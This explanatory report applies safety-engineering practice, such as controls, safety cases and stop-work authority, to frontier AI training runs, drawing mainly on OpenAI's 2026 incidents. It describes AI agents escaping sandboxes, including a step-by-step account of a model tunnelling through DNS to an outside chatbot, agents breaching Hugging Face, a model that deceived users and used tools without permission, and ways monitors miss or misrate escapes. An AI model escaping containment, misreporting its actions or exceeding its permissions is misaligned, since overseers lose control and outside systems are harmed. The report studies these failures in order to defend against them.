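| Filtering the training data | Remove, in part | The model learns less about a dangerous subject but may work some of it out. |
| Using a smaller or more specialised model | Substitute | The job goes ahead with less ability to do harm. |
| Training without live internet access | Remove, or engineer | The hazard is gone if no connection exists. If equipment blocks a connection, that equipment is a barrier. |
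| Isolation | Engineer | Sandboxes and separate machines contain the model's actions. |
| Restricted privileges | Engineer | Software refuses actions that the job does not need, though staff decide the exceptions. |
| Alignment training | Disputed | It changes what the model tends to do and leaves its abilities in place. |
| Blocking safeguards | Engineer | Software stops a dangerous request or action, but it has to recognise the danger first. |
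| Monitoring | Engineer, or administer | A monitor that halts the run by itself is a cut-out. One that alerts a person depends on the response. |
| Human review | Administer | Protection depends on the reviewer's time, skill and attention. |
| Helping outsiders defend themselves | Protect | Better disease surveillance or software repairs reduce the harm if other controls fail. |

Data filtering shows how hard removal can be. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the biological knowledge a model needs for vaccine research overlaps with the knowledge it would need to help modify a pathogen. Filtering out all of this knowledge would make the model much less useful, and the model might still combine harmless material in unexpected ways. Researchers are also trying to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge after training. For now, the Forum reports, developers rely more on safeguards applied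 after deployment, because they can implement and assess them more reliably. These safeguards are lower in the hierarchy of controls, and developers rely on them partly because the options higher up don't work well.

OpenAI has proposed a much broader form of removal. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay in which the company calls for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and for adjusting those limits as confidence in safety techniques grows. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the limits is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations. Like effective compute, perplexity is easy to measure but only indirectly related to danger. The proposal depends on other developers agreeing to it, so a safety manager planning a run today cannot count on it.

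Developers can already train models without live internet access. In a November 2026 account, OpenAI says it considers this the responsible way to train frontier models, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Its sandboxes restrict what the model can do, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computers, and a further perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams continuously test whether this containment holds. The need for that testing is a good sign that the arrangement belongs on the engineering rung, because the policy of removing internet access depends on equipment to enforce it.

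### The dispute over alignment training

Alignment training aims to make a model act as its developers intend, for example by rewarding honesty about its actions and penalising attempts to cheat a grader. It could plausibly belong near the top or bottom of the hierarchy of controls.

The argument for ranking alignment high among the controls is that it acts on the source of the danger. A model with no tendency to break into other systems would be safer in any setting, even one without a sandbox. OpenAI called alignment the first line of defence when it published guidelines for training in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomes monitoring as an extra defence but rejects it as a medium- or long-term answer to a model that keeps trying to get round its restrictions.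 He thinks a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it patches each incident without fixing the underlying tendency.

Alignment training resembles employee training, which safety engineers class as an administrative control. The person or model can still do harm and has to behave well every time. The Frontier Model Forum says that current methods change surface behaviour without altering the underlying capabilities, and that the field lacks reliable ways to assess how well those methods work.

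OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that no company can put a model in every situation it might meet, so staff have to generalise from tests and monitored use. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what the company had expected. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often each one would misbehave.

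Controls near the top of the hierarchy are usually both close to the source of the hazard and reliable. Alignment training is close to the source, but there is not yet good evidence that it is reliable. A developer should therefore invest heavily in it while designing a training run's other controls as though it might fail. OpenAI takes much the same position for the research stage, saying it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment can still be called the first line of defence, since safety need not depend on the first line.

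### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI organises its protections into four layers:

- **Model alignment** makes the model less likely to attempt something harmful.
- **Sandboxing** limits what it can reach if it does.
- **Blocking safeguards** stop particular actions or outputs.
- **Monitoring** looks for trouble so that people or software can intervene.

The company says the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal deployment that uses tools.

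The balance between the layers changes as a model moves towards release:

| Stage | What the model can reach | Where the weight falls |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Sandboxed environments, with no live internet during frontier training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | Much more of the internet, staff messages, code and company infrastructure | Alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring |
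| Release | The people, organisations and computers that use the product | Alignment and system-level safeguards, with monitoring in most settings |

IT之家 reports that OpenAI's safeguards during internal use focus on attempts to bypass security limits, data leaks, and sensitive information going to unauthorised destinations. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Staff judge at each stage whether the combined protections suit the model's abilities and access.

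A coding assistant needs access to code to be useful, but as its access grows, the company depends more on alignment, the layer of protection it finds hardest to measure. Before internal use, reviewers therefore have to judge whether good behaviour in a sandbox is evidence of good behaviour outside it. OpenAI acknowledges related gaps: its monitors may miss misbehaviour, its own researchers' use of a model may not represent other people's, and a safeguard that blocks an action also prevents staff from seeing what the model would have done next.

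Monitoring depends partly on how much the model reveals. A monitor can catch cheating more easily if the model writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning. OpenAI evaluates how well its models can be monitored, which it calls "monitorability", during training and before deployment. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers not to let automated graders see the model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could reward reasoning that looks good to the grader, which would weaken monitoring.

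### Writing a control that somebody can check

"Staff will monitor the run for suspicious activity" is an intention. It names no one to ask, and an auditor could never show that the company had failed to do it. A control that somebody can check needs an owner, a performance standard, a test, and an action to take on failure. Here is one for the specimen training run, with invented figures:

| Part | Entry |
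|---|---|
| Hazard | H1: the model can reach systems outside its sandbox. |
| Control | Software reads the network log and halts the run if the model tries to contact anything except the internal copy of approved packages. |
| Owner | The run's security engineer, by name, with a named deputy. |
| Performance standard | Miss fewer than 1% of forbidden connections, and raise no more than five false alarms a week. |
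| Test | Before the run, and after any change to the monitor or network, plant 300 harmless test connections of varied kinds. The monitor must catch them all. |
| Action on failure | If the monitor fails a test or stops working, the run halts. The run owner may restart it only after a repair and a new test. |

The standard includes false alarms because engineers who receive hundreds of them will start to ignore the real ones.

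The number of test cases follows from the standard. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would still catch all 300 connections about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so a perfect result is fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. If staff planted only 30, the same monitor would catch them all 74% of the time, so a perfect result would be almost no evidence. Even 300 cases are weak evidence if they are all alike or if real problems look different from anything the testers imagined. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real adversary to have, so that the results err on the side of caution.

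OpenAI's monitoring of research has several of these parts. According to Help Net Security, the requirement covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as a model called Sol, and later expanded to every use of Astra with tools. It sets a target time for alerts and identifies the teams that receive serious ones, which are expected to pause the activity if they cannot soon establish that the alert is false. An outsider could check much of this. The published description gives no minimum detection rate, so a monitor could send every alert on time and still miss most of the problems it is meant to detect.

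OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an attack success rate for another safeguard, which protects a model's private reasoning from people who would use it to train an unprotected copy. In an internal test, attacks succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its first set of safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with its newer ones. The 0.2% rate is a baseline for the next version to improve on. But the model changed along with the safeguards, so the safeguards may not explain all of the improvement.

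### How dependence weakens layers

Suppose a developer has a sandbox, a blocking safeguard and a monitor, and each misses 10% of dangerous cases. If they failed independently, together they would miss only 0.1%, or 10 cases out of 10,000, like the three checks in the drift example.

Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all three layers in 2% of cases, perhaps a fault in a service that they all depend on. In the other 98%, they fail independently as before:

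0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%

The three layers together now miss about 210 cases out of 10,000, some twenty times as many as if they failed independently. Nearly all of the misses come from the shared cause. Even if each layer's 10% miss rate already included those failures, the combined rate would still be about 2.1%.

These invented figures also show which improvement is worth paying for.

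| Arrangement | Share missed | Cases missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% | 10 |
| Three layers with a 2% shared cause | 2.1% | 210 |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that the shared cause also defeats | 2.0% | 201 |
| Three layers, with the shared cause cut to 1% | 1.1% | 110 |
| Three layers with a 2% shared cause, plus a fourth layer that it does not affect | 0.2% | 21 |

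Adding another layer of the same kind barely reduces the number of misses. Halving the shared cause nearly halves them, and adding a separate layer removes nine-tenths of them.

An AI developer's safeguards may fail together for several reasons. A monitor built from the same model it watches may share that model's blind spots. Two safeguards may run on the same servers or be controlled through the same administrator account. If staff tune every safeguard on the same test cases, all of them may be weak against whatever those cases leave out.

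Tests of individual layers cannot reveal the 2% shared cause, because each layer would appear to miss about one case in ten. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both individually and in combination. Individual tests help locate a weakness, while combined tests can expose problems between parts that work correctly alone. With a 2% shared cause, staff would need about 150 varied combined tests to have a 95% chance of encountering it. Combined tests take substantial resources, so a team may be tempted to run a dozen and multiply the layers' individual failure rates instead. That multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, which the team has not established.

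### What the controls cost

OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for monitored inference, according to Help Net Security. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it because the model attempts each task many times. If monitored inference made up 40% of the company's total compute, for instance, the monitoring would add 8% to that total. OpenAI says the increase varies from one training or evaluation job to another.

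A monitor's design affects its cost. OpenAI uses small classifiers to inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of one). These classifiers pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. According to the Frontier Model Forum, simple classifiers like these need little computing power but may not handle unfamiliar or complex cases, and developers generally have to retrain them for each new model. A language model acting as the monitor is easier to set up but costs more to run. Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases well, but they are slow and may have to read private material.

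The delay a safety control causes can be a bigger burden than the computing power it uses. The stricter rules for research environments required substantial engineering and caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security. In August 2026 OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports, and the company later said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It did not say how much money either pause cost.

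All these figures come from OpenAI, and other companies' costs may differ. They suggest that a developer should compare controls over several years, because it pays most of the cost of rebuilding its network once but pays for monitoring on every run. Rebuilding the network is the stronger control, but it may look more expensive if the developer compares costs for a single run.

### Accepting the risk that remains

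Someone has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. AI companies mostly govern themselves. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. The agencies weigh a technology's benefits against its possible harm, developers have to show that their products are suitably safe, and outside bodies inspect them.

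Few developers state a measurable risk tolerance, as the scores for the twelve frameworks showed. Most rely instead on the judgement of named people or committees. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group advises the leadership, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework may also define catastrophic risk differently from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, so anyone who accepts a risk at OpenAI needs to specify which definition they used.

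This kind of judgement is better than a default because an identifiable group has to make it. But "sufficiently" is imprecise, and a committee under commercial pressure could gradually accept more risk than it used to.

Some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate residual risk more explicitly. The Frontier Model Forum describes models that compare the risk with and without safeguards, using test results and experts' estimates of how many adversaries there are and how hard they would try. Analysts then vary the assumptions to see which affect the estimate most. In the three-layer example, the estimate depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If the company expects 50 dangerous cases a year, independent layers would let one through about every 20 years (50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year). With the 2% shared cause, one would get through about every year (50 × 0.021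 = 1.05). A committee told only that there are "three layers, each 90% effective" cannot tell which of these two rates it is accepting.

Even without an agreed tolerance, the people who accept a risk can explain their decision so that others can challenge it. They should record the harm that could still happen, their best estimate of its likelihood with a range, the assumptions that would change the answer if they were wrong, and the reasons for not adding a further control. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Anthropic did part of this for Claude 4 by publishing its reasons for considering the remaining risk low enough, together with operating requirements for keeping the safeguards effective. An acceptance should lapse if those requirements are no longer met. It also needs an expiry date, because a month later the same training run may produce a more capable checkpoint that the committee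 has not considered.

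## Authorising the work, monitoring it and stopping it

Even when the risk on paper is acceptable, a job at a DOE nuclear site may not start until someone has checked that the controls in the plan exist and work, and an official has then given permission. Staff monitor the job while it runs and stop it if it goes outside its limits. A training run needs the same treatment, but it is harder to supervise because a model can act much faster than the people watching it.

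### Permission to start a nuclear facility

A DOE contractor must write a **safety basis** and have DOE approve it before operating a nuclear facility. The safety basis consists of a documented analysis of what could go wrong and the controls that analysis relies on. Together they must give reasonable assurance that the facility will not endanger workers, the public or the environment. The operating limits, like the pressure limits in the earlier vessel example, come from the same analysis.

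Before a new facility starts, or an old one restarts after a long shutdown, it also goes through a **readiness review**. Reviewers who did not prepare the facility inspect the equipment, question the operators and watch them carry out drills. The contractor normally does its own review first, and DOE then sends a team. The reviewers identify which faults the contractor must fix before starting and which can wait, and a designated official decides whether work may begin.

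The two procedures catch different mistakes. A safety basis might correctly show that a plant is safe with two working pressure gauges, but reviewers checking readiness might then find that nobody has connected the second gauge. Operators might also perform every drill perfectly at a plant whose safety analysis overlooked a chemical reaction.

A full readiness review can take weeks, which would be excessive for most training runs. An afternoon might be enough for the example run, which trains a model to fix faulty programs. Someone from outside the team would try to open a forbidden connection from the sandbox, send a false top-priority alert without warning the engineer on call, and time how long the run took to stop.

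### From safety basis to safety case

The nearest counterpart in AI to a safety basis is the safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A regulator sets goals, and the operator has to argue that its system meets them. This approach suits a technology too new or too varied for a fixed list of rules.

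*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It counts designing, training and fine-tuning a model, and adding safeguards to it, as development. A company could therefore need a safety case long before it has anything to release.

### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in training on 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models got past the network restrictions around a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes them in detail. The guidelines require a team to document its alignment training, containment and monitoring before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run.

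For alignment, staff look for training tasks that let a model earn a high score by cheating, and track whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For containment, they attack their own sandboxes and the infrastructure behind them. The Indian Express adds that they should use checkpoints from frontier runs as the attackers, after a safety analysis, and attack every service the model could access during training. Staff keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. For monitoring, they set a deadline for responding to top-priority alerts, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert in time.

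A second person then writes a dissent report, setting out any flaws they find in the safety case and their own estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and both count in their performance review. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.

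OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run when a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines a safety case. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, if a model turns out to be misaligned, staff should also be able to trace where else the company has used it, for example to generate data or grade other models, and remove its influence.

Much of this resembles DOE's system. In both, the manager who wants the result is also responsible for the hazard, and work needs explicit approval under stated conditions. But DOE's approval comes from outside the contractor, whereas the leaders who can veto a run at OpenAI all work for the company. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would like the board and members of the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power does not rest with one level of management.

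The guidelines have other gaps. The Indian Express reports that they cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. They ask for monitors with high recall, meaning they catch most real problems, but neither 卜 nor The Indian Express reports a minimum rate. thezvi wants attempted misbehaviour by a model to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it, but does not find this in the guidelines. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks to show that the remaining risk is small.

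Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, raises a more basic objection about the burden of proof. He thinks OpenAI assumes that reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He wants the company to guarantee, before a run starts, that it will not interfere with anybody else's systems. DOE's rules put the burden roughly where Heelan wants it, but they require only reasonable assurance, not a guarantee.

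OpenAI does not claim to meet the full standard yet. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Aircraft engineers can use decades of data on metal fatigue, but a training team is trying to produce abilities that no earlier model had, so evidence from the last model may not apply to the next. This difficulty is also a reason to authorise a run in short stages and ask for fresh evidence at each one.

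### A specimen safety case

A short safety case for the specimen run might begin with this claim: *training from checkpoint K-40 for up to 21 days, under the scope statement, carries an acceptably low risk that the model will break into another organisation's systems.* Three smaller claims support it. All the evidence is invented for this example.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
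| The model cannot reach systems outside its sandbox. | Its only way out leads to the internal copy of approved packages. Two separate barriers block everything else, so a single fault does not let it out. | Engineers traced every connection from the sandbox. A more capable model tried to escape for five days and failed. | There may be a route that nobody tried. One settings file may control both barriers. |
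| If it does get out, the run will stop before the model can break into anything. | The monitor halts the run at the first forbidden connection, and a break-in takes much longer than a halt. | The monitor caught all 300 planted connections. In a drill, every sandbox stopped within 50 seconds. The model's fastest success on the hacking test took 40 minutes. | A real connection may look unlike the planted ones. A badly secured target might take seconds. |
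| The model's hacking ability will stay within the range that the hazard analysis covers. | Staff test it every three days and halt the run at a score of 40%, which leaves a margin below the 50% limit. | K-40 scored 22%. In comparable runs, scores rose by at most two points a day. | There were only six comparable runs. The model might hide its ability during tests. |

The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Catching 300 planted connections shows that a monitor can detect them, but stopping a break-in also depends on how quickly the run halts and how quickly the model works. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for claiming that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack and citing evidence without an argument to connect the two. This leaves a reviewer with no stated assumption to challenge.

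Whoever writes the dissent report can start with these doubts. She might open the settings file and find that it does control both barriers. The first claim then fails, and the team has to separate the barriers before the run can start. Because there are few comparable runs, the team could test the model daily for the first week. The team probably cannot rule out that the model is hiding its ability, so the leaders who approve the run have to decide whether to accept that doubt, and sign the decision.

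The case should also list the conditions under which it lapses. For this run, it would lapse if the team changed the checkpoint, if scores rose by more than two points a day, or if a model anywhere in the company escaped by a route that this sandbox also has.

### Have AI safety cases drifted from safety engineering?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that most researchers writing about AI safety cases have adopted the term but not enough of the method. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model lacks dangerous abilities or that its safeguards work.

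The critics compare this with aircraft, whose safety depends on engineering decisions made throughout development. Test flights are only part of the argument that an aircraft is safe, and finding no problems in a finished model is likewise only part of the argument for a chatbot. On this view, the chatbot's safety case should also cover how the company chose its training data and whether it considered the risks of a new design before building it.

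Their objection also goes to the reason for using safety cases at all. AI researchers justify them by pointing to their record in nuclear power and aviation. If researchers leave out the techniques that those industries use, Feakins and colleagues argue, that record no longer supports them. They give several examples of drift:

- One paper suggests turning successful arguments into fixed standards, although safety cases are supposed to change with the system and its setting.
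- The same paper recommends reviewing a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Risk cases were originally an alternative to safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them.
- Another proposes separate cases for separate stages, such as pretraining, which could hide how a decision at one stage affects the next.

The worst outcome would be what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which staff write a document to confirm a decision the company has already made. Some AI researchers fear this too. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Feakins and colleagues cite, argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. The York researchers answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, which staff gather throughout development. Greenblatt's worry still seems reasonable, because a team whose job is to argue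 that its run is safe has little incentive to look for evidence that it isn't. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible precaution against this.

The AI researchers have some defence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* included development. Feakins and colleagues criticise the framework by Clymer and colleagues most, but acknowledge that Clymer and colleagues said it could be adapted to decisions about continuing training. The field is also only a few years old. A defender could add that nobody can yet meet the standard implied by the comparison with aircraft. Aerospace engineers can calculate how a thicker part will behave, but AI researchers cannot reliably predict how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour, so they have to rely more on testing the resulting model.

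That last point explains why developers rely on testing, but it doesn't justify neglecting everything else. Whether a sandbox has an internet connection, who may change a grader and how fast a run can be stopped are ordinary engineering decisions that staff make before the model is finished. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the critics' concerns by covering training, but they cover only reinforcement learning and so keep the separation between stages that the critics dislike. Neither side has much practical evidence. The York researchers' worked example draws on theoretical sketches and does not show that their method would find more hazards at a real company.

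### Who may stop a run

DOE's worker safety rule lets workers refuse a task that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, if there is no time to go through the usual procedures. They may also stop work when they discover a serious hazard. They do not have to persuade a manager before stopping, but someone must approve the restart. An AI developer should adopt the same arrangement, because an unnecessary halt wastes some computing time, while failing to halt when necessary could harm people outside the company.

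At OpenAI, the teams that receive serious alerts can pause a run. Help Net Security identifies them as the safety, security and research teams. In November the company announced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs. A researcher or a monitoring system can send it the order to stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identification number from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as terminated.

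OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine because research code is scattered across many teams and changes constantly, while the code that runs models is central and uniform. Control Room is also "fail-closed", so if the service breaks down, every request for model output fails until it recovers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to frontier research in November and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest. The company also keeps checking for models running outside the system.

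OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. This makes the safety case a condition of starting work, much like DOE's operations authorization. But the requirement ensures only that somebody approved a case, so a job with an extra tool or a wider network connection could still run under an old approval unless software also compares the job's settings with the case.

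CIOL notes that the underlying research process may continue after Control Room cuts it off, so a program the model has already started in its sandbox might keep running. Control Room alone would therefore not meet the specimen run's constraint that a stop must end every sandbox.

### Adding up the response times

OpenAI has published three targets. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaces a concern. The responding teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or else pause the activity. Control Room needs at most 35 seconds to cut off the model after it receives the order. If each stage takes as long as it is allowed, the total is 60 minutes and 35 seconds:

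30 min + 30 min + 35 s = 60 min 35 s

The halt itself takes 35 seconds, about 1% of that time. OpenAI is working to eliminate this delay, which comes from a cache of recent permissions. That would help, but cutting five minutes from the alert or the decision would save more than eight times as much time.

The specimen run allows 300 commands in two hours. At that rate, one attempt could issue about 150 commands in 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and 1,000 simultaneous attempts could issue about 150,000, including about 1,500 in the final 35 seconds. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that preventing future incidents would require safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and two 30-minute stages are too slow to meet that standard.

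A developer can shorten the delay by halting a run automatically whenever a serious alert appears and letting people decide whether to restart it. This removes the second half-hour, leaving at most 30 minutes and 35 seconds. But false alarms would also halt the run. If the specimen run's monitor raises five a week and each halt lasts two hours, the run loses ten hours a week, or about 6% of its time. That loss seems acceptable for a run that could damage other people's computers, but it may not be for a small experiment without tools.

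The hour also starts only when the monitoring system flags a concern. If the monitor misses an escape, none of the three targets applies, and the model may continue until the run ends or somebody notices by chance.

### The escape of 20 September

The September incident is a real test of these targets, although it happened before Control Room existed. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* describes it, drawing on OpenAI's technical report. The model had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. When its search tool did not provide enough information, it tried Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo directly. Those attempts failed because the training environment sent most web traffic to an offline store of saved pages.

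The model then tried the domain name system (DNS), which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The environment's DNS server could look up real records for some names on the internet. The model found that it could send messages and receive answers through these lookups, and used them to contact an outside chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France and received the answer "Paris". It then wrote a script for the connection and sent 18 more questions, but never identified the author. Fourteen of the questions contained clues from its task, and the other four were about ways to search the web, fetch websites or find services that could carry more traffic over DNS.

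The model had an ordinary research task and kept looking for ways to complete it. Nobody had told it to test its restrictions. Engineers who carefully listed the sandbox's web connections could still have missed the hazard, since they may think of DNS as a directory and forget that it can also carry messages.

The timing was as follows:

| Time | Event | Since first contact |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model receives an answer from outside | 0 min |
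| 10:02 | The monitor raises a top-priority alert | 12 min |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer acknowledges it | 15 min |
| 10:32 | The 30 minutes for a decision would end | 42 min |
| 12:34 | The run stops | 2 h 44 min |

Other reports time the alert slightly differently. Business Today says that the monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* says about 15. Either way, the alert came in about half the 30 minutes that OpenAI allowed itself for a decision. The failure came after the alert. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*, the reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) also reports that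 somebody stopped the run by hand. That was about two hours after the 30-minute limit.

If Control Room had been available and the team had taken its full 30 minutes before using it, the model would have lost the ability to act at about 10:33, about 43 minutes after its first contact. But a faster switch helps only if someone or something uses it, and in September the reviewer knew about the problem for almost two and a half hours before the run stopped.

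The guidelines that OpenAI published eight days later do not clearly solve this. They call for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a top-priority alert in time, but in September somebody acknowledged the alert after three minutes. A safer rule would start a timer when the alert appears and halt the run when the time is up, even if somebody has acknowledged the alert, unless a named person has recorded a reason to believe it is false.

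A readiness review might have exposed the weakness earlier. Before the run began, the team could have sent the reviewer a false top-priority alert, asked them to acknowledge it and do nothing else, and seen that the run would continue.

OpenAI then searched for similar cases and found others in which agents had reached outside services through DNS. Mediafax reports that the monitor had rated some of them as less severe than it should have. In some cases, it treated the escape as failed because the agent had not obtained the information it wanted, although the agent's requests had left the sandbox. A forbidden connection should therefore be enough to stop a run, whether or not the model gained anything from it. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent this kind of escape, and limited DNS lookups to a short list of names and record types.

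### Replaying the July break-in

OpenAI also tested its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity from July. Business Today reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If the team had then taken 30 minutes to decide and 35 seconds to halt the agents, it would have stopped them about an hour after the escape and more than 29 hours before the breach.

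On this evidence, an hour would have been fast enough in July. But the 30 hours depended on how long those agents took to reach their target, and a more capable model might need far less time. The replay also measured only the alert, not whether a tired engineer would have recognised it as serious at three in the morning or whether the run would have stopped when she gave the order. In September the alert was prompt but the halt was slow, which suggests that recognising the alert and stopping the run are the steps to worry about.

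Caution is also warranted because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the July incident, and a system that detects the attack its designers have just examined may do worse on a new one. The company could get better evidence by asking people who had no part in building the monitor to invent escapes, then planting those escapes among ordinary work without telling the responders. It should time the whole sequence, from the first forbidden action until the last sandbox stops.

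### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI has twice stopped much larger amounts of work. It used the two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 to strengthen its research environments and test them with attacks. Help Net Security reports that the largest planned run remained on hold after the pause, while staff used smaller runs to check the safeguards and collect evidence about the model's behaviour. Nuclear operators similarly bring a new reactor up to full power in stages. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, an OpenAI research leader, as saying the company was committed to higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development".

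OpenAI paused training a second time in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. Accounts differ on the reason. Hindustan Times says OpenAI decided to pause after the DNS escape, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says the company's incident report also links the pause to the escape. IT之家 instead links it to a growing number of reports that agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly. Both may have contributed, since OpenAI confirmed on the day it disclosed the escape that its models had also accessed information from US government websites.

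The reports also differ on how much work stopped. Hindustan Times describes a pause in training with tools on the most capable models, while DonanımHaber says it also covered evaluations and a wide range of other tool use. According to The Insider, training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. That fits the 11 days reported elsewhere if OpenAI counted from the day of the escape. The company did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with additional alignment measures and tests.

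These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders can stop valuable work and keep it stopped for days or weeks, but weaker evidence of stop-work authority in DOE's sense, because the leaders acted after models had got out. A working system would also produce many small halts that outsiders never hear about, such as an engineer stopping one run for an hour because its network log looked odd. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those halts followed false alarms.

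### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Late in September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In parts of a *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

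The *Journal* presented this as one of the clearest signs so far that misbehaving agents could slow the industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated it as a normal decision not to ship a model that would not have been good for users. The accounts also differ on whether the decision was final. The *Journal* wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, but OpenAI later described "holding back" models such as this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company hopes to train later versions from the same base model.

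OpenAI told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused in September, so this decision was separate. Staff had tested a finished candidate, and the company refused to let it move to the next stage, which did not involve interrupting a job in progress. The decision is still encouraging because internal test results changed a commercial plan before customers received the model. But a model that exceeds its authority, as staff found this one did, can also cause trouble during internal use, and a decision about release does not settle what the company may still do with it internally.

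### Whether staff can object

A stop-work rule is useful only if people dare to use it. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* report published by DT Next, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to senior executives months before the July break-in. They worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the executives added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously, has internal channels for them, and had slowed some of its development.

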